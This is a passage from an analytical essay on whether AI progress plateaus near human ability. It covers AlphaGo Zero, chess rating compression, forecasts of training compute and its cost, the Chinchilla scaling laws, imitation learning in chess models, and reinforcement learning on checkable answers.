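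Much of the range in Grace's data comes from differences in practice. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* points out that Carlsen has played chess for hours a day since he was five, and argues that people differ much less in how fast they learn than in what they have learned. AlphaGo Zero's training supports part of this. Researchers needed decades to find a method and the computers to run it, but the program then went from random moves to surpassing AlphaGo Lee in a day and a half. Grace's numbers describe the decades of research, while Yudkowsky's picture fits the program's training. A forecaster should use the timescale of decades if they expect new methods to arrive one field at a time, but has less reason to if they expect a single system that can learn most fields by itself.

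AlphaGo Zero was a slow learner by another measure, the number of games it played. The same post estimates that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life, and AlphaGo Zero played roughly a hundred times as many in its first three days.

Grace suggested that general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, while she estimated that a human brain twice the size would gain about 300. She extrapolated from a modest correlation between brain size and intelligence among living people to a brain seven standard deviations larger than average, so the estimate is very weak evidence. She also wondered whether faster hardware had driven most of the progress in chess, but the later Stockfish test suggests that hardware accounts for half or less.

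### Work without a perfect simulator

AlphaGo Zero had an exact simulator of Go. It could try a move, know precisely what position would follow, and finish a game in minutes at almost no cost. Most work has no such simulator. If each attempt at a task took a month to show its result, 4.9 million attempts made one after another would take about 400,000 years. Running them in parallel would be faster, but would require a very large number of patients, factories or lawsuits to experiment on.

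A program can also master one game and be no good at another. AlphaZero's algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, such as protein folding and the search for new materials. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thinks the outside world imposes a speed limit on AI, says in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that substantial generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view, as would truly convincing simulations. Developers have since applied reinforcement learning to language models in mathematics and software, where programs can check the answers.

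### Where perfect play sets the limit

The game itself eventually flattens these curves. Experts believe that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw. As programs approach it, they draw more often, and a draw pulls two ratings together. If the better program wins a share w of its games and draws the rest, its lead is

D = 400 × log₁₀((1 + w)/(1 − w))

AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, which gives it a lead of only 100 rating points because draws compress the gap. With 10 wins and 90 draws the lead would be 35 points, and with 2 wins and 98 draws it would be 7. The best rating on the Swedish list rose by only 29 points between 2019 and July 2020, which might be an early sign of this compression, though one year is too short to tell. Even so, the 2020 leader was 676 points above Carlsen's record, enough for an expected score of 0.98 against him if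 the two scales are comparable. Go matches like AlphaGo's have no draws, so Go ratings aren't compressed in this way, and nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play.

Draughts programs have reached their limit. In 1994 a program called Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title when illness forced him to withdraw. *Checkmate for checkers* (Geller, 2007) reports that in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta worked out how either side can guarantee a draw from the opening position, which made their program unbeatable. AI Impacts notes that an unbeatable program could still get better at beating opponents who make mistakes.

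## Training compute and the predictions that it would become unaffordable

A chess program can't improve beyond perfect play, but most work has no such limit. In the late 2010s, several researchers expected progress to be limited instead by the money available for training. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis, reported that AlphaGo Zero had used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The analysis attributed progress in AI to better algorithms, more data and more compute. Compute is the easiest of these to measure, and in many fields more of it led predictably to better results.

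If ability depends on compute and compute costs money, the largest training run that anyone can afford sets a ceiling on ability, at least until somebody finds a cheaper method. This argument appealed to forecasters because they could estimate the limit from the size of the American economy, which is easy to look up, when early data on the growth curve couldn't show where it would level off.

### Ten times more every year

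OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second. OpenAI assumed that training used a third of this capacity, which gives a little under 0.006 petaflop/s-days. Counting the network's additions and multiplications directly gave 0.0054.

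From 1959 to 2012, the compute used to train well-known systems doubled about every two years. After 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold a year, though OpenAI rounded this to tenfold. Better chips contributed, but most of the growth came from researchers spending more to run more chips at once. OpenAI believed that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. The table starts from $5 million and continues the trend for ten years.

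| Year | Hardware at 2018 chip prices | Hardware if chip prices halve every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 2020 | $500 million | $250 million |
| 2022 | $50 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $5 trillion | $625 billion |
| 2026 | $500 trillion | $31 trillion |
| 2028 | $50,000 trillion | $1,600 trillion |

Even the lower 2028 figure is more than ten times the yearly output of the world economy. OpenAI noted that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware, and concluded that absolute limits were "far away". The gap in dollars was large, but at tenfold growth a year, $5 million becomes a trillion in a little over five years. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually stop the trend, and said only that the trend could last several more years and that nobody should be confident it would end soon.

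### The growth that followed

This growth slowed almost immediately. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. The researcher Alex Lyzhov concluded that the doubling time had increased to more than two years.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, reconciled the two findings with data on 123 systems. Compute for ordinary systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began to train a few systems with at least about a hundred times as much compute, and compute for these systems doubled roughly every ten months. OpenAI's trend line ran from ordinary systems to giant ones, so a single jump looked like part of a steady rise. Lyzhov measured the flatter stretch just after the jump. Sevilla and colleagues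 were not confident that the two groups are truly distinct, but their account explains how careful studies could find doubling times of both three months and two years.

Growth then picked up again. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence range of four to six. This is half the rounded 2018 rate of tenfold a year. Over five years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by about 3,000, while tenfold growth multiplies it by 100,000.

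Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which it describes as similar to GPT-4 in training compute. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. Companies therefore kept funding larger runs past the level of the human brain, which Erdil estimates performs about 10^24 operations in thirty years. GPT-4 exceeded that figure more than tenfold, and Grok 4 exceeded it about five-hundredfold.

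To convert operations into dollars, Epoch AI uses the formula

cost = operations / (peak speed × share of capacity used × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If Grok 4's training ran at a third of that speed, it needed about 420 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost $840 million. Epoch AI's estimate was around $490 million, according to *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*. Estimates of this kind can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

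Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models since early 2025, so nobody outside the companies can confirm that fivefold growth continued into 2026. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive known training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4. That is roughly a doubling each year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year.

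Secrecy may explain the gap, but companies may also have chosen not to train larger models. Each earlier GPT model had been about a hundred times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 would have needed some 10^27 operations of initial training to match that growth. OpenAI broke the pattern after the very large GPT-4.5 disappointed users in early 2025. A company that can afford a larger training run may still decide against it because the money would be more useful elsewhere.

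### Nine figures, which nobody could afford

Jérôme Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, told a conference in July 2019 that the growing need for compute was keeping him up at night. He thought Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford to spend on one experiment (VentureBeat 2019). He expected researchers to keep using more compute, though with growth slower than tenfold a year, and thought better software would have to make up the difference. Facebook had an example of such software to show that day in Pluribus, a program that could compete with world-class poker players after training on $150 of rented computing.

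In December he went further, telling Wired that a top experiment might cost seven figures but would never reach nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that" (quoted in Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*).

Pesenti's July forecast was right. His December forecast failed within six years, since training Grok 4 cost nine figures on either estimate above. No publicly documented run has yet cost ten figures, so that part of his forecast is still literally true, but a lack of money is no longer a good explanation for it. OpenAI spent a reported $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

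The forecast did not account for how much customers would pay for AI. In 2019 a giant experiment was a research expense for a company that earned its money from advertising. Once chatbots and coding assistants sold well, a training run became more like a factory, which investors will finance if they expect its products to sell. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In a later interview with Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine learning tools, Pesenti included scale among the things that were working. He placed himself "squarely in the middle" between Gary Marcus and the enthusiasts.

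### The price of a better ImageNet score

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, tried to work out, first from theory, how much compute each improvement requires. A flexible neural network works best when it has more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples, so the parameters must grow with the data. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so doubling the data quadruples the compute. In general, error falls at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the data and sixteen times the compute. If performance means the reciprocal of error, compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

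The compute requirements looked worse in practice. The researchers collected 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and three other tasks, though many of the papers gave no details of compute. On ImageNet, error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.11. Compute therefore rises as roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error takes about 500 times as much. The 95% confidence range for that exponent ran from 7 to 13.9. A cruder measure, which multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time, gave an exponent of about 14.

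The best ImageNet error at the time was 11.5% with a single guess per photograph. Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times more compute and cost about $100 billion. That factor matches the fourteenth power from the cruder measure, since (11.5/5)^14 is about 116,000. The ninth power gives only about 1,800, which would lower the cost to around $2 billion. An exponential curve fitted the past data about as well as the power law but put the cost at $10^19, a hundred million times higher. Armstrong found the same problem with damping terms, that curves with similar fits to past data can give very different forecasts.

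Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to spend $100 billion on ImageNet, and nobody has. They used the figure to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become. ImageNet turned out to be a poor test of the forecast because roughly a tenth of its official labels are wrong. Even a perfect program would miss the 5% error target, however much anyone spent, and a power law that falls steadily towards zero error does not account for this minimum.

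The wider forecast was that compute would soon constrain deep learning and push researchers towards methods that needed less of it. Researchers did find more efficient methods, but companies used the efficiency gains to train even larger models. Compute also became cheaper than the projection assumed. Reaching the 5% target was projected to take 10^28 operations, twenty times the number used to train Grok 4, which would cost about $10 billion at Grok 4's estimated price per operation. The comparison is rough because Thompson and colleagues counted the operations the hardware could have performed, while Epoch AI counts those it actually performed.

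### A model as expensive as the American economy

Two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, put prices on OpenAI's trend. Google then charged about $450 for a petaflop/s-day of computing at full speed. GPT-3 had taken about 3,600 of these, or $1.6 million, though $4.6 million was a more realistic figure because chips never run at full speed. The trend called for just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. The price of a single model would then pass several famous projects:

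| The trend's cost for one model | Equivalent | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
| about $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of the economy | October 2024 |
| More than $20 trillion | The annual output of the United States | June 2026 |

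Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027, because training compute was growing far faster than chips were improving. Chip supply set a similar limit. Lohn and Musser estimated, probably generously, that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. By December 2025 a model on the trend would have needed all of them for three years. Even if the true number were ten times higher, that date would have been only a year later.

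Those who predicted that training would become unaffordable also pointed to an engineering obstacle, because the largest models no longer fitted on one chip. A single copy of Megatron-Turing, a language model from 2021, occupied 280 graphics processors, which had to pass results to one another constantly. Some experts doubted that engineers could spread the work much further.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not broken already. The next table shows that they were right by comparing their version of the trend, extended at the same rate, with estimates of the compute actually used, in petaflop/s-days.

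| Model | Trend at its release | Estimated compute | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 20,000 | 3,640 | about 5 times |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 20 million | 190,000 | about 100 times |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 6 billion | 5.8 million | about 1,000 times |

Their prediction of GPT-4's compute was also good, within a factor of three of the amount it is estimated to have used. They assumed a model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and about $200 million.

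They were less accurate about what would follow. They expected progress to depend more on algorithms and specialised applications than on scale, and advised governments to focus more on attracting and training researchers than on outspending rivals on compute. But fivefold annual growth is still very fast, and according to Epoch AI, scale remained the main driver of progress. Engineers also overcame the communication problem, at least for a while. By 2025 the leading AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

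Even the Apollo comparison, which Lohn and Musser used to show how extreme the trend was, has partly come true. The biggest cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70% a year, and they expected similar growth in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American output, compared with 2.2% for Apollo. But this money pays for the whole industry, including data centres used to answer customers' questions and choose advertisements. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

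### How better algorithms make compute go further

A training run can produce a better model with the same amount of compute if researchers find a more efficient method. Forecasters often multiply the growth in physical compute by this gain in efficiency and call the result growth in effective compute. If physical compute grows fivefold in a year and a better method halves the compute needed for a given result, effective compute grows tenfold.

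Measurements of efficiency differ widely. The table combines figures from OpenAI, Lohn and Musser, and Thompson and colleagues.

| Result to reproduce | Reduction in compute | Period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet | 2 times | 17 months | 1.6 |
| AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 25 times | 6 years | 1.7 |
| ImageNet results across many papers | 10 times | 3 years | 2.2 |
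| English to French translation | 61 times | 3 years | 3.9 |
| AlphaGo Zero's level at Go | 8 times | 1 year | 8 |

The highest rates come from short periods that include a major invention. The translation figure, for example, reflects the arrival of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and inventions of that size are unlikely to come every three years. For language models, a common working estimate in 2025 was about threefold a year.

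If efficiency triples each year, fivefold growth in compute gives fifteenfold growth in effective compute. The 2018 trend with image recognition's slower efficiency gains would have produced similar growth, since 10 × 1.7 is 17. On these numbers, faster efficiency gains almost entirely offset the slowdown in physical compute growth. But if efficiency improves by only 1.6 times a year, effective compute grows eightfold, and at 3.9 times it grows almost twentyfold. Uncertainty about efficiency matters about as much as the difference between the 2018 growth rate of compute and the present one.

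Lohn and Musser raised a good objection to counting on these gains: algorithms had been improving throughout the boom, so past progress already included their contribution. To compensate for slower growth in compute, efficiency has to improve faster than it did before. Thompson and colleagues added that a method which reproduces an old result with less compute may do less to improve the best results. They also suspected that finding better algorithms takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. If so, a shortage of compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

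### The limits now in view

Training time may be the next constraint. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around 2027, with an uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029. If they then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by training across several sites.

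More chips need more electricity. The largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Companies can build a gigawatt site in about two years, so electricity and construction seem more likely to delay the next few sites than to prevent them.

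Chip production is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Memory may also be a bottleneck, because AI chips need a fast type that only a few companies make. Rents for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, a sign that demand was growing faster than supply. But the computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by their supplier, Broadcom, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

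Leading developers have so far outgrown the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that they can grow no faster than chip production, and continued fourfold growth would require spending on AI to more than double every year. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of present world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI itself greatly speeds up the economy.

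Epoch AI's publications differ in emphasis. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch expects the growth of compute at the top developers to slow within a few years unless they come to dominate the industry, and its training-time estimate suggests a possible slowdown after 2027. But on its November dashboard, Epoch writes that current trends "appear set to continue through 2030". OpenAI's internal plans fall between the two. The company forecasts more than 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, which would be somewhat slower growth than the yearly tripling of 2023 to 2025.

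The case for an earlier slowdown is better supported because it is based on the industry's finances, while the dashboard mainly extends existing trends. Even the optimistic view leaves little room for further growth after 2030. If the cost of the largest run grew 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it would reach about $260 billion in 2030 and more than $3 trillion in 2032. These estimates do not account for the limited stock of human text or any decision by companies or governments to slow down.

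A financial limit would slow growth in training compute but not stop it. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If yearly spending stayed flat and chips kept improving at that rate, the compute developers could buy each year would still double about every 20 months. Training compute grew at almost exactly that rate between 1952 and 2010, before deep learning became dominant.

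## Language models, trained first on human text and then on checked answers

A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, which suggests that it can at best equal those people. This is the strongest argument for a ceiling at human level, because cheaper chips and larger budgets would not raise that ceiling.

### Predicting the next word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text. If the model gave that token a probability p, its loss is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over a vast collection of text.

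Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable, like the name that follows "My sister is called". The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

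The researchers used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, to an earlier model called Gopher, and to two hypothetical models.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
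| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times Chinchilla | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Training compute grows with the product of N and D, so each imaginary model needs a hundred times as much compute as the one in the row above. Each hundredfold increase roughly halves the distance to the floor, from 0.25 to 0.12 and then to 0.06. The returns diminish steadily, with no sudden cutoff.

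Gopher and Chinchilla used the same amount of training compute, but Gopher was four times as large and trained on far less text. That balance was normal at the time. Under an earlier scaling law, by Kaplan and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute should go toward a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

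The usual rule is now to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some developers train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

### Why the floor in the formula is not a ceiling on ability

The first estimate of the constant E, which seems to be the limit a forecaster needs, was inaccurate even though it was based on hundreds of experiments. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper, working out each loss from the colour of its dot. Their corrected formula has a floor of 1.82 and predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla. The correction shrank the gap between the floor and Chinchilla's predicted loss from 0.25 to 0.16, removing more than a third of the apparent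 room for improvement.

The original team confirmed that its software had stopped searching for the best constants too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula less accurate still. One sign of the error was a confidence interval so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify. The advice about balancing model size and data still holds, because the corrected formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the faulty one implied about 70.

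The floor measures how unpredictable the text is, not the limit of a model's ability, so this correction does not mean that progress will end much sooner. An ideal predictor still could not reliably predict the sister's name, but it would use everything that the earlier words reveal, which might include how a proof ends, given how it begins.

Loss is also an average, so it can hide large changes on the rare tokens that an ability depends on. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a hard argument, and that a better model raises that token's probability from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045. That is too small to notice in a loss of 1.94, even though only the better model can follow the argument. A forecaster may therefore predict the loss of next year's model quite accurately and still not know what the model will be able to do.

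### Whether a predictor can beat the people it predicts

The forum post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* answers someone who made the imitation argument at a housewarming party. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the same argument to Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and was then chief scientist of OpenAI. Sutskever replied that predicting words well requires understanding the thoughts and circumstances that produced them. He said a model with that understanding could work out what a person of exceptional insight would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the model would get the insight, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people, though he expected this to work only "to a pretty decent degree".

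Yudkowsky (2023) gave a more concrete reason in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. A web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its primes. The person who wrote "8,633 = 89 × 97" started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that has read only "8,633 =" must factorise the number to predict the rest. Other text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, which the researchers may not have been able to foresee. An essay may have taken days to write, but the model has a limited number of computing steps for each word.

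Yudkowsky concluded that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Some readers objected that nearly any task, done perfectly, is harder than being a human, and that real models fall well short of perfect prediction. One reader defended the narrower claim that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

The narrower claim is enough to show that the imitation argument is not a proof. It doesn't show that a model of practical size will get past human ability, since the model may reduce its loss more easily by improving its guesses at names and idioms than by learning to factorise. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that "next-token predictor" describes how developers train a model, not how the trained model works. A person is a predictor of the next sensation in the same sense.

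### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the imitation argument on chess in *Transcendence*. They took human games from a set of about a billion on the website Lichess and trained small language models to predict each game's written record, one character at a time. The training data included no board positions or rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another from those rated up to 1,300, and a third from those rated up to 1,500. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

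The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. By the Elo formula, a 500-point lead means an expected score of about 0.95, so the first model would have beaten the best players it trained on almost every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass the best players in its training data.

The gains appeared only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its predictions. If the model gives move i a probability p_i, then at temperature τ it plays that move with probability

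p_i^(1/τ) / Σ p_j^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it expects people to play it. Near 0, it almost always plays the likeliest move.

Suppose that in some position, players find the best move 40% of the time and make each of six blunders 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates them perfectly also plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and near 0 practically always, because the best move is more common than any single blunder. Lowering the temperature thus works like taking a majority vote among the players. This can also make play worse: if 60% of players make the same mistake, a model near temperature 0 will almost always make it too.

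Zhang and colleagues proved, under simple assumptions, that a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best player in its data, because it reproduces the average of the players, and an average can't exceed the maximum. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature almost to 0 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average. In a few positions the gain was more than five points, and avoiding a blunder in one of those can decide a game.

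Players must also make different mistakes from one another, and the third model may have failed because the players in its training data didn't differ enough. In the positions common enough to measure, their choice of moves varied less than in the other two sets. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000.

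Imitation seems to have had a ceiling of around 1,500 in these experiments. Voting removed the mistakes that players did not share and then stopped helping. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the results of its own games, had no comparable limit. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the sources it learned from. In skill denoising, the model removes its sources' errors. In skill selection, it draws on the best source for each question, so it might answer medical questions like a doctor and legal questions like a lawyer, and know more than either. In skill generalisation, it combines what its sources know to answer a question that none of them could. Selection is probably why chatbots know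 about more subjects than any one person does. Generalisation matters most to whether models stop at human ability, but Abreu and colleagues studied it with simulated experts, so their work doesn't settle how far it goes with real human text.

### A limited stock of text and a disappointing model

Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, if developers ran out of text and D stopped at 14 trillion tokens, the data penalty would stay at 0.086, and no increase in model size could bring the predicted loss below 1.78.

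Under the rule of equal growth, the amount of text has to rise with the square root of compute. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the growing demand with the total stock of public human-written text. In a later revision, they expected training sets to match that stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train small models on extra text. They also listed ways to continue, including machine-written text, learning from other fields with plentiful data, and methods that need less data. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that the text would run out one day, though he thought there was still a lot left.

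Well before then, in late 2024, some people were saying that language models were reaching a plateau and that nothing better than GPT-4 would appear, as Carlini (2025) recalled in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. By his account, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on essentially every benchmark. Anthropic had not released the largest version of Claude 3.5, which it had said would probably arrive in 2024. Carlini was about to join Anthropic, but he wrote that he had no inside information.

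A new model can disappoint customers who expected a large improvement even if the scaling law holds perfectly, so their disappointment does not necessarily show that progress has stalled. By the 2022 formula, training a model like Chinchilla with ten times the compute would close only about 29% of the gap between its loss and the lowest loss the formula allows.

Sutskever drew a similar conclusion about scale after leaving OpenAI and founding the company Safe Superintelligence. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

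### Rewards for right answers

When Carlini wrote, reinforcement learning had already produced gains that people who talked of a plateau had not expected. OpenAI's o1 and o3, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned partly from problems whose answers a program can check.

Suppose a developer gives a language model a mathematics problem whose answer is 42. The model writes 16 solutions, and a program compares each final answer with 42. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. If four solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right solution is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training then makes the steps in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely, in proportion to these differences. The developer repeats this with thousands of problems.

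The model doesn't need a human solution to copy, and it may earn the reward with a method no person would have used. But this training still depends on the earlier training on human text, which has to make the model good enough to succeed sometimes. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, each scores exactly the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all 16 succeed, so developers need problems that are hard for the current model but that it can sometimes solve.

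The early gains from reinforcement learning took relatively little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on reinforcement learning for an experimental version of R1, or 3.75% of the compute it had used for training on text. The paper also reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for this kind of training in o3 as in o1. Developers could increase this compute so quickly because it started as a small share of the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute used for training, it can grow only as fast as the total does.

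David Silver, first author of the AlphaGo papers, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, largely accept that human data has a limit. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes them as writing that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge drawn from it is "rapidly approaching a limit". But in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) don't think this limits AI as a whole, because they expect new systems to gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine the knowledge people already have does not answer how it can learn to solve problems for itself. His own best evidence that machines can learn this way comes from games.

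### A fitted curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to reinforcement learning and estimated its ceiling directly:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that reach the right answer on problems kept out of training, and C is the compute spent so far. R₀ is the starting value of R, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve is logistic, with the logarithm of compute in place of time. When B is 2, about the value in their best runs, tripling the compute from C_mid raises the gain from 50% to 90% of its total.

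The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems. In the largest, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The later results stayed close to the prediction. Of the several training recipes they compared, their own had the highest ceiling, at which the model would get at most about 61% of its attempts right, however long it trained.

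A ceiling of 0.61 is well below the top of the scale, so the scale did not cause the flattening. Ordinary engineering choices moved the ceiling, so it wasn't a general limit on reinforcement learning either. In one early comparison, doing the last part of the network's arithmetic at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The main problem had been small numerical mismatches, though the change made little difference to the same model once the other improvements were in place. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but raised its ceiling. A much larger model had an even higher ceiling, and it overtook the small model with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning.

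*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) casts doubt on estimates of such a ceiling. Most training runs end long before the plateau appears, and a formula with no ceiling, in which performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, also fits them. Each formula accounts for more than 99% of the variation on average, and in mathematics each predicts performance reliably up to twice the compute used in the fit. Predictions for coding and planning vary more.

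Researchers control the experiment here and can measure as often as they like, but they still face Armstrong's difficulty that early data may not reveal the ceiling. Extrapolating to twice the compute is also a short step compared with the tenfold increase developers make from one model to the next.

### From known answers to new theorems

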